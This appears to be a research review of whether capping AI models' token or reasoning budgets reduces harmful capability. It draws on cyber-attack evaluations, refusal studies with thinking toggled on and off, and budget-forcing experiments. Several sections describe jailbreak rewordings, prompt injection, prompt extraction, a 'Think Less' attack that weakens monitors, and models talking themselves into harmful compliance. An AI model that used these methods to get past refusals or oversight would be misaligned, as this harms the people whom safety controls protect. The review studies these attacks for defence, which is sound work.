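Hacking is at the other extreme. The main set has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a security flaw to read a secret string. All ten models that attempted them were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) had already reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

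Success on these tasks grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. The effect of changing the budget is therefore predictable, at least on average, but an operator has to cut the budget severely to reduce success much. For example, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Returning it to 5% would require a 25-fold cut, with each halving removing only about five points.

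Price alone won't keep attackers to a small token budget. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

### A simulated break-in

The case for a token cap is strongest for long attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks. In the larger network, an agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a company's internal database. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular skill to get this gain.

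A 10-million-token cap would cut an agent's progress by up to 37% (1 − 1/1.59). It would reduce complete attacks by more, since an agent that stops at step 15 hasn't stolen anything. AISI reported in July that no model had finished the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a 10-million-token cap would have prevented every complete attack on that network.

The time a human expert would need for the attack is less certain, as AISI first estimated 14 hours and later about 20. The second network, an industrial control system, was too hard to provide much evidence about token caps, because the best models completed an average of fewer than two of its seven steps.

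Neither estimate accounts for an active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to attack a simulated network while another defended it. The attack took 12 hours and 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes against an undefended network. It still succeeded, because the defender had left default passwords on the monitoring software. If the tokens an attack needs grow with its duration, a cap would stop attacks on well-defended networks sooner than the tests imply. But the defender was the same model and had to work for as long as the attacker, so if the cap applied to every user, the defender would have been using up a limited budget too.

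### Long tasks of every kind

A token cap stops the corporate attack because the attack is long. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. In both sets, this token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

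A token cap cuts off long tasks first, whatever their purpose. If it stops a 14-hour attack, we should expect it to stop many 14-hour programming jobs too.

How selective a cap is depends on what the honest customers are doing. If a medical question service capped each task at a million tokens, then on AISI's figures its customers would lose almost nothing, and nobody could use the service for the corporate break-in. The same cap on a programming agent would remove about a fifth of its success on the two software sets, assuming AISI's 25% is a gain relative to the success rate under the cap.

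A programming company might do better with a higher cap. A cap of 16 million tokens lowered the models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro by only 0.3 points, and the break-in needed at least 30 million tokens. The longest jobs that most customers have may use fewer tokens than the shortest attack that does serious damage. A cap set between the two would block serious attacks but few ordinary jobs.

I doubt that such a gap would stay open, though, and so should an operator.

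Customers are giving agents longer jobs. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

Length is only part of the explanation, because extra tokens help only if the model can use them. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes. The results on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, fit this view. The larger budget raised their scores by 15.5 points with feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, where the models could test their ideas by running code, the feedback made almost no difference.

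Whether an agent can test its own work doesn't distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones, since a programmer's agent can run its tests just as an attacker's agent can try its exploit. A model can't test a laboratory procedure that way, so a token cap may have the least effect on advice about making a pathogen or a poison.

### Attackers and defenders on the same budget

If caps cut off tasks based only on their length, they should sometimes hurt defenders more than attackers. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) provide a way to check this in *Beyond Success Rate*. They gave the same models 39 capture-the-flag challenges and 31 questions from a defensive exercise, in which an agent searches a company's security logs to work out how an intruder got in. In most runs, each attempt could cost up to $2.10. They then rescored the finished attempts, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as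 failures.

They report the scores with and without the lower cap, and the selectivity in the last column is calculated from them:

| Model | Offence: full budget → $0.80 | Defence: full budget → $0.80 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% → 55.6% | 93.9% → 91.3% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% → 76.1% | 73.0% → 73.0% | No loss on defence |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% → 91.5% | 81.0% → 74.1% | 0.3 |

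The cap reduces Opus 4.8's offensive ability more than its defensive ability, as a safety control should. But it reduces GPT-5.5's defensive ability about three times as much as its offensive ability. These figures are rough. The 95% interval for Opus's loss on defence runs from 0 to 7.1 points, and a loss of 7.1 points would lower its selectivity to 3.3.

The cost of an attempt explains much of the difference between these two models. In the main runs, Opus averaged about $0.81 per attempt on offence and $0.31 on defence, while GPT-5.5 averaged about $0.36 on offence and $0.61 on defence. For both models, the cap hurt performance more on the more expensive kind of task.

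DeepSeek v4 Flash doesn't fit this pattern, because its attempts cost nearly the same on attack and defense. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that an attacking agent can use extra money to explore further and recover from a false start, while a defending agent often spends it on more searches after missing the important evidence. When they doubled DeepSeek's defensive budget to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

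The exercise used in the defensive test has been public since 2017, and some models seem to have memorized parts of it. Given only the questions, without the logs, Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%. A memorized answer takes few tokens, so a cap doesn't affect it. For most of the questions, the agents also received the answers to earlier ones, which shortened the work. If an agent had to investigate a new incident from the beginning, a cap would probably hurt defenders more and lower Opus's selectivity below 9.

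Refusals separated offensive from defensive tasks much better than the token budget did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 offensive attempts and still scored 88.4% on defence. That result holds only for users who don't find a way past the refusals.

### Short answers about biology and chemistry

Published studies of token budgets concentrate on hacking, software and mathematics, and a full curve for biological or chemical hazards is hard to find. Meta has published results at two settings. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives scores for the model with its ordinary thinking, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta left refusals out of the scores, so they reflect ability:

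| Test | Ordinary thinking | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4% | 52.0% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Practical work with dangerous human pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (WMDP-Bio) | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice (WMDP-Chem) | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3% | 93.7% |

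Switching off the extended reasoning would lower the pathogen score by 8.5% of its value and the two multiple-choice scores by about 2%, while the molecular biology score would rise. These effects are small, given that Meta describes the extended reasoning as using substantially more computation. But both versions reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show what a severe cap would do. It also covers only dangerous tasks, and the selectivity ratio depends on ordinary tasks too.

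A severe token cap would probably still leave a current model able to beat most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, since earlier models did so without long reasoning. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released before models that reason at length became common, scored 33.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median expert as early as February 2024. SecureBio has since tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at a very high thinking setting. It scored 52.0% on the same test, more than any of the experts, but SecureBio did not repeat the test at lower settings.

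A cap tight enough to affect short answers would also affect ordinary questions. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) tested a model on MMMU, a university-level exam with pictures, at five thinking budgets:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

The whole curve fits within 16,000 tokens, so the caps of several million tokens that would stop a network attack wouldn't affect it. At the tightest cap, the model's score on harmless exam questions was 19% lower than its best, and also lower than the 68.9% it scored with thinking switched off.

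Dangerous biology can also involve long projects, but a person can do the long part. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices access to chat models for tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Someone working this way can ask for help in many short exchanges, so a token cap on each exchange would hardly hinder them.

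### How long a fixed cap would last

Models improve, so a cap that stops an attack this year may not stop it next year. A model's time horizon can help estimate how long a cap would work. The horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses 80% for its hacking tasks. For the best models in AISI's July summary, the horizon was roughly 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens and 2 hours with 2.5 million, so a 20-fold cut in tokens shortened the horizon about sevenfold.

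AISI also estimates that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The following calculation assumes that this continues:

Doublings needed to go from 2 hours to 14 = log₂(14 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.8

Time needed = 2.8 × 4.7 months ≈ 13 months

After about 13 months, a new model under the cap could do what the best model can do today without it. It may reach that level sooner. For models released in the year before the summary, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would cut the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, and the new model would reach that level in eight months. The slower rate is the better one to use here, because the cap would limit the new model to 2.5 million tokens. For each month cut from the doubling time, the new model would reach that level 2.8 months sooner.

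The operator could keep tightening the cap instead. If the relationship between tokens and horizon stayed the same at lower budgets, holding the horizon at 2 hours would require cutting the budget to about a third every 4.7 months. After a year, the cap would be about 160,000 tokens, which would rule out much ordinary software work.

Newer models need fewer tokens for the same task, which is part of the problem. The regressions in McFadyen and colleagues imply that, on hacking tasks of average difficulty, the newest model wrote about 75% fewer tokens than the oldest, released a year earlier. The reduction was about 33% on TerminalBench and 19% on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures cover only tasks that the models could solve, and the hacking results come from a partly different group of models. If the difference is real, a fixed cap loosens faster for hacking than for ordinary software work, so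 it becomes less selective over time.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep shortening their models' reasoning, since tokens cost money. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to leave out reasoning that contributed little to its answers. On four sets of mathematics problems, its average response shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. A cap of 2,000 tokens would have interrupted the original model on most problems and the retrained one much less often.

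The simulated break-in also shows a fixed cap becoming less protective, this time over a longer period. AISI found that with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A fixed cap would still keep a newer model well below what it could do with more tokens. But the risk to a company's network depends on what the attacker's model can do under the cap, so the delay is useful only if defenders use it to fix their systems.

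## Refusal with thinking switched on and off

Turning off a model's written reasoning limits what the model can finish, as a token budget does. It can also change whether the model agrees to help, which is C(g) in the expected-harm formula. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba with a built-in thinking toggle.

### One set of weights, two modes

The software turns off Qwen3's thinking by starting the model's reply with an empty, closed thinking region, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. Alibaba trained the model on replies with and without reasoning, so after an empty region it goes straight to its answer. The weights are the same in both modes.

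Researchers could instead compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, but two models differ in more than their reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3, which are built on the same base model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories, Think gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests and Instruct to 3.9%. Reasoning might explain the gap, but the developers also trained the two versions with different data and objectives. The rates also varied across each version's three released training stages, from 3.0% to 5.3% for Instruct and from 7.6% to 12.2% for Think.

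With the toggle, a difference between the two modes must come from the switch or from chance. But it doesn't show how reasoning affects safety in general, because Alibaba trained each mode on its own examples, and one mode may have had better refusal training.

The idea of suppressing thinking for safety is older than Qwen3. In *SafeChain* (early 2025), Jiang, Xu and colleagues forced an empty thinking region on DeepSeek's R1 models, which had no setting to turn thinking off. This method, which they called ZeroThink, produced safer responses than the default or any other setup they tried. They suggested that the models have a good safety instinct that long reasoning can override.

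Part of the gain may come simply from the scoring, because Jiang and colleagues assessed the safety of the trace (the written reasoning) as well as the answer. On one set of harmful requests, 22.4% of the R1 models' responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. Deleting the trace would make all of those responses count as safe without changing any answers.

### Three comparisons on Qwen3

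Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models on 1,636 harmful requests, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, an industry benchmark. Each model responded once to every request with thinking on and once with it off. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer gave the user real help with the harmful request. Latif and colleagues also used two other judges. SORRY-Bench's own judge marks whether a reply fulfils the request, and Llama Guard 2 is a safety classifier from Meta. The table shows the share of responses that each judge marked as unsafe, first with thinking off and then with it on:

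| Parameters | Claude Haiku 4.5 (all requests) | SORRY-Bench's judge (SORRY-Bench only) | Llama Guard 2 (AILuminate only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% → 52.8% | 68.8% → 82.8% | 20.1% → 33.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% → 40.8% | 50.6% → 72.8% | 9.3% → 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% → 18.9% | 31.3% → 53.2% | 4.3% → 10.1% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 58.6% | 3.6% → 9.1% |

Thinking raised the rate in every row, but by Haiku's count the rise at 8 billion parameters is slight. Among the 1,626 requests that got an answer in both modes, thinking added a net 28 unsafe answers, or 1.7 percentage points. If the toggle had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about 5% of the time (p = 0.0535). Results also vary between runs with the same settings. Latif and colleagues ran one OLMo model twice on SORRY-Bench, and its unsafe rate was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other.

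*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on harder prompts. It used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests with tactics taken from real users' conversations, and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. With thinking on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion, the largest increase.

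Mao and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the reasoning traces. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model first classified the request as harmful in its reasoning, then generated a reason to answer it anyway. They call this "self-jailbreak". In Qwen3-32B, the most common reason, at 59%, was that a warning would be enough to make the answer acceptable. Another 37% involved an imagined innocent purpose, for example that the person asking how to build a bomb could be a student.

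A reversal of judgment describes the traces well, but it probably doesn't cause most of the harmful answers. With thinking off, the 32-billion-parameter model had no trace in which to reverse its judgment, yet it still gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the prompts, about three quarters of the rate with thinking on.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that thinking made Qwen3's answers safer or riskier depending on the size of the model. They used 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six categories and three levels of severity. They checked each answer for refusal phrases, and GPT-4o scored it from 0 to 3 for risk and again for how feasible it would be to carry out. Thinking made answers riskier in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. It made the mid-sized models' answers safer, with more refusals and less usable content.

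Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a harmful question as if it had a legitimate purpose. In their main results, the 235-billion-parameter model gave no explicit refusal to 79.6% of the queries, compared with 46.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But they tested only one Qwen3 model of the larger size, so the reversal could also come from how Alibaba trained that particular model.

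An earlier study's results mostly match Latif and Mao's. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) tested four kinds of jailbreak on the small Qwen3 models and found that the jailbreaks usually succeeded more often when thinking was on, with an exception at 1.7 billion parameters.

### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most clearly for the mid-sized models. Thinking made them less safe in Mao and colleagues' test but safer in Gao and colleagues' test.

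The judges are probably a large part of the reason. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) also gave Qwen3-8B 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts with thinking on, and report that it complied with 85.7% of them, more than twice the 41.4% that Mao and colleagues counted as harmful. Ri and colleagues used the votes of four classifiers to determine whether the model had refused, whereas Mao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which classifies replies as safe or unsafe. A reply that plays along with a jailbreak's story but contains nothing dangerous would therefore count as compliance for Ri and colleagues but not as harmful for Mao and colleagues.

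Latif and colleagues' table shows the same sensitivity. At 8 billion parameters, turning thinking off lowers the unsafe rate by 9% according to Haiku, 37% according to SORRY-Bench's judge and 60% according to Llama Guard 2, though the three did not all judge the same requests.

Gao and colleagues' scores take into account how feasible an answer is to carry out, so they are closer to C × Q, the help given per request, than to C alone. The group's third measure, searching for refusal phrases, is crude. When Jiang and colleagues checked automatic judges against human labels on reasoning models, searching for refusal phrases matched those labels 70.2% of the time and Llama Guard matched them 88.2% of the time.

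Results also depend on the choice of prompts. In Ri and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the blunt requests in AdvBench and 91.2% of the expert-written attacks in FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety. Reasoning might help a model recognize an openly harmful purpose but lead it to misjudge a disguised one. That would fit Mao's and Gao's results but not Latif's, in which thinking raised the unsafe rate even though the requests were mostly undisguised.

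Some studies judge the reasoning as well as the answer. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either part was unsafe, the rise in unsafe responses with thinking on grew from 1.7 points to 5.2 at 8 billion parameters. This method favours the off setting, which produces no reasoning to judge. It is still right for an open model, whose users can read the reasoning, but not for a commercial model that hides it.

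Latif and colleagues also ran their two larger models with 4-bit weights and the two smaller ones at 16 bits. Each model had the same precision with thinking on and off, so comparing the two modes within a model is fair, but an 8-billion-parameter model at full precision might respond differently to switching thinking on or off.

### How early the model commits

Ri and colleagues asked how much of the decision to refuse happens during reasoning. They tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The test set had 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many chosen because models tend to refuse them by mistake.

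They first trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, using its last-layer activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one refusal and one compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A probe that saw only the text of that token did little better than guessing. The signal appeared abruptly near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

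A prediction can be accurate without the matter being settled, so Ri and colleagues also intervened. They cut each trace after its first 20%, had the model write eight final answers from that point, and measured how much the answers disagreed about whether to refuse. If a fraction q of the answers are refusals, the measure is

Disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 0.44. The average was below 0.2 for every model, so more than half of the shortened traces must have produced eight matching answers. The average fell further when the traces were cut later.

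This shows that the answers after a cut agree with one another, but it doesn't prove that the missing 80% of the reasoning would have left them unchanged. Another experiment supports that conclusion more directly. In between 15% and 34% of traces, the text swung at some point between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to how often the model refused.

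This is another reason to doubt that self-jailbreak causes most harmful answers. The model may have been going to comply from the start, even when it mentions a danger in its trace and then explains it away as if it had changed its mind.

### Harmful compliance against over-refusal

Ri and colleagues then compared full thinking with none. They generated 32 answers to each prompt in each condition and recorded whether the majority were refusals. The majority was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. This is compatible with Mao and colleagues' result, since a net rise of six points requires as few as 6% of prompts to change.

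Where thinking changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more often with both, while GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious about both. Thinking mainly changed how readily each model refused, and did little to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The three Qwen3 comparisons used only harmful requests, so they could not have detected an increase in mistaken refusals. If turning thinking off makes Qwen3-8B refuse more requests of every kind, some of the improvement in safety comes from a change that also makes the model less useful to honest users. As a hypothetical example, suppose turning thinking off prevents 60 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests and causes 20 mistaken refusals per thousand harmless ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful, it would cause 33 mistaken refusals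 for every harmful answer it prevented.

Other methods of making reasoning models safer can involve the same tradeoff as switching thinking on or off. Ri and colleagues tried nine methods, and none reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any of the four models. For example, starting Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a short sentence about thinking of safety first cut its harmful compliance from 86.9% to 68.2% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 13.5%.

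Thinking can also cause problems when a model classifies content instead of responding to it. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that thinking raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy at spotting unsafe content from 54.5% to 65.8%. But with the threshold set to allow only 1% false alarms, the model caught 3.5% of the unsafe content with thinking on and 21.7% with it off. Operators who use a model as a throttle's danger monitor, as in Rauba and colleagues' least-privilege design, therefore shouldn't assume that thinking makes the monitor better.

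### Frontier models

Fixed-weight comparisons on the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find. Latif and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only at one setting each. As graded by Haiku, these models gave unsafe answers to 2.5–4.3% of the AILuminate requests and 3.4–5.5% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

Rates that low make the toggle's effect hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%, a researcher would need about 6,700 requests at each setting, or somewhat fewer if both settings got the same requests. Outsiders can no longer make some comparisons, because Anthropic doesn't let customers turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5.

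Switching thinking on or off could still have a measurable effect on refusals, because these models refuse much less reliably when a request is reworded. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23.2% of the original SORRY-Bench requests, according to that benchmark's judge, and 58.5% when Latif and colleagues used versions phrased as logical arguments.

### What the toggle does to C(g)

Turning thinking off usually lowers C(g) for Qwen3, by between 9% and 26% on Mao and colleagues' figures. So this throttle doesn't seem to weaken Qwen3's refusals, whereas removing one active expert did weaken Qwen1.5-MoE's. But the effect is too inconsistent to rely on. Turning thinking off would tend to make GPT-OSS-20B comply more, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest the same for mid-sized Qwen3 models. An operator would have to test each model on both harmless and harmful requests.

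A lower C(g) also doesn't show that the model knows less. Latif and colleagues put the SORRY-Bench requests into 20 styles, including ciphers, translations and persuasive appeals. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B fulfilled 37.1% of the original requests and 92.6% of those in the most effective style, so even without thinking, it could evidently produce most of what it had refused.

Attackers can also remove most of the benefit of turning thinking off by rewording their requests. On the original requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's fulfilment rate was 21.5 percentage points higher with thinking on than off. With the rewording style that worked best against each mode, the gap was 5.4 points.

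None of this measures Q(g). Turning thinking off probably lowers Q for tasks that need calculation or planning. The drop may be smaller than expected, because *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) both found that some reasoning continues inside the answer. As with a reasoning-length cap, Q should hardly change for facts the model can simply recall.

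## Refusal at different reasoning lengths

A thinking toggle turns reasoning on or off, whereas a reasoning-length cap can stop a model after 100 tokens, 16,000 tokens or anything in between. Experiments have found that shorter reasoning can either strengthen or weaken refusals, so an operator cannot assume that a lower cap will make a model safer or less safe. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker wants and how the developer trained the model to reason.

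### Budget forcing

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control reasoning length. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the closing marker at the limit, as in the cap that Oladri and colleagues describe. It can also add the words "Final Answer:" so that the model gives the best answer it has so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the closing marker when the model tries to stop and writes "Wait" instead, and the model continues from there. In one example, a model counted the r's in "raspberry", got two and tried to finish. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

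Only shortening the reasoning is a throttle. Lengthening it uses more computation, but lets researchers test a wider range of lengths. *Does Thinking More always help?* (2025) combines the two to make a model think for an exact number of tokens.

Budget forcing interrupts a model's reasoning as well as changing its length. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model scored 67% on reasoning problems with no written reasoning, but only 17% when software cut its reasoning off at a tenth of the usual length. Forcing a model to continue can also cause problems. It raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' own model on competition mathematics from 50% to 57%, but blocking the closing marker too often could trap the model in a loop. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) to continue made them less accurate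 in almost every case, because they reopened questions they had already settled.

### Attacks on a written rule

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning protects a model comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while attackers tried to make them break a rule. In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker wrote that text to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. One attack filled it with examples that all ended in the wrong answer. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also defeated most attacks that planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

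Very short reasoning sometimes protected the model as well. When the attacker tried to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest amounts of computation, succeeded more often at slightly higher amounts, and failed again beyond that. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had too little computation at the lowest amounts to follow the attacker's pattern. A severe throttle could protect a model in the same way, but a model too weak to carry out the attack would probably be too weak for much ordinary work.

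The results for harmful requests were mixed. Forty human testers tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. When another AI model rewrote the harmful requests, longer reasoning gave little protection. The attacking model often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information, which o1's policy allowed. The grader still compared the reply with the original request, so it could count a permitted answer as a successful attack.

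Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models, using budget forcing with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They tested three kinds of attack. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that the model is supposed to process, such as a document to summarise. Prompt extraction tries to make the model reveal a secret in its own instructions. The third kind is a plain harmful request, taken from SORRY-Bench. The table shows how often models resisted at the shortest limit and at the longest, first judged by the answer alone and then by whether the reasoning contained anything harmful:

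| Attack | Answer alone | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% → 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% → under 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% → 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Various models: down by 20–40% |

In the middle column, longer reasoning helps the model resist the first two attacks but makes no clear difference to the third. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how clear the rule is. For the first two attacks, the prompt states the rule, such as not to follow instructions in a document, and a model with more tokens can check its behavior against that rule. The third attack uses harmful requests, which are often ambiguous, and more reasoning doesn't settle whether the model should refuse them.

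An operator who caps a web-browsing agent's reasoning, to limit what it can do for a malicious user, may therefore make it easier for a malicious web page to take control of it. Neither the selectivity ratio nor the expected-harm formula includes this risk, because both cover only users' requests. Attackers may also shorten the reasoning themselves. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "Think Less" attack, a prompt that gets the model to reason less so that other attacks work better, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. They point out that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but this would be much less useful if the operator had already shortened the model's reasoning for every user.

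### Harmful aims in pieces

Longer reasoning can also help a model recognise that a request is harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, and scattered them through the text of books. They then asked the model to describe the complete procedure. Across 15 models, 95% of responses were safe when a 64,000-token text contained the request in one piece, but only 42% were safe when the model had to piece it together from fragments.

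They then varied the effort setting of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. This is the share of its responses that were safe when the request was in fragments:

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Fu and colleagues also report averages across all three text lengths they tested of 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The low-effort average doesn't fit this model's scores of 72% and 12%, which would give an average of at least 28% even if the third score were zero. The trend still holds, because safety rises with effort at every length.

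With the long text, lowering the effort from high to low raised the rate of harmful answers from 37% to 88%. The judge counted an answer as harmful only if it fully met the harmful aim, so vague or garbled answers counted as safe. Low effort evidently made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests but left it able to help with them, which is the opposite of what a safety throttle should do.

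The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests why. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, its reasoning at low effort averaged 311 characters, or a few sentences. In 72.7% of cases it combined the fragments but did not recognise the result as harmful. At high effort it wrote more than 12 times as much and made this mistake in 13.0% of cases.

Both models come from the same family, though, and that family may be unusual. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in Ri and colleagues' tests that became more cautious with thinking, and it did so on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Other models might gain less from higher effort, and some of the gain here may come with more mistaken refusals.

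### When the reasoning is visible

The pattern reverses in the right-hand column of Wu and colleagues' results, because an attacker who can read the reasoning doesn't need the answer. Each token is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk adds up as it does over repeated jailbreak attempts. If the risk is one in ten thousand per token, it reaches 1% over 100 tokens of reasoning and 80% over 16,000. This calculation assumes that the risk per token stays constant, but it may drop almost to zero once a model has firmly decided to refuse. That could be why the fall was smaller for harmful requests than for the other two attacks.

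How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a secret password or bomb instructions can copy them from the reasoning, even if the model then refuses. But an attacker who plants an instruction in a document usually wants the model to act on it, so it matters little if the model mentions the instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it. Wu and colleagues make this point, and it means the steepest fall in the table, for planted instructions, is also the least worrying.

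A cap would reduce these leaks, but hiding the reasoning would prevent most of them without making the model weaker. Participants in a red-teaming contest that Wu and colleagues cite still made both o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also use tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can cause damage before there is any answer to inspect. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside software while reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, Phi-4-Reasoning's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so the simulation demonstrates the risk but doesn't measure it in current agents.

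### When shorter reasoning is safer

Capping reasoning makes some models safer even when only the final answer is judged. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models…* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the reasoning of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the StrongREJECT requests, harmful compliance fell fairly steadily as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to single digits. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, it stayed high as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to 32, then fell sharply below that.

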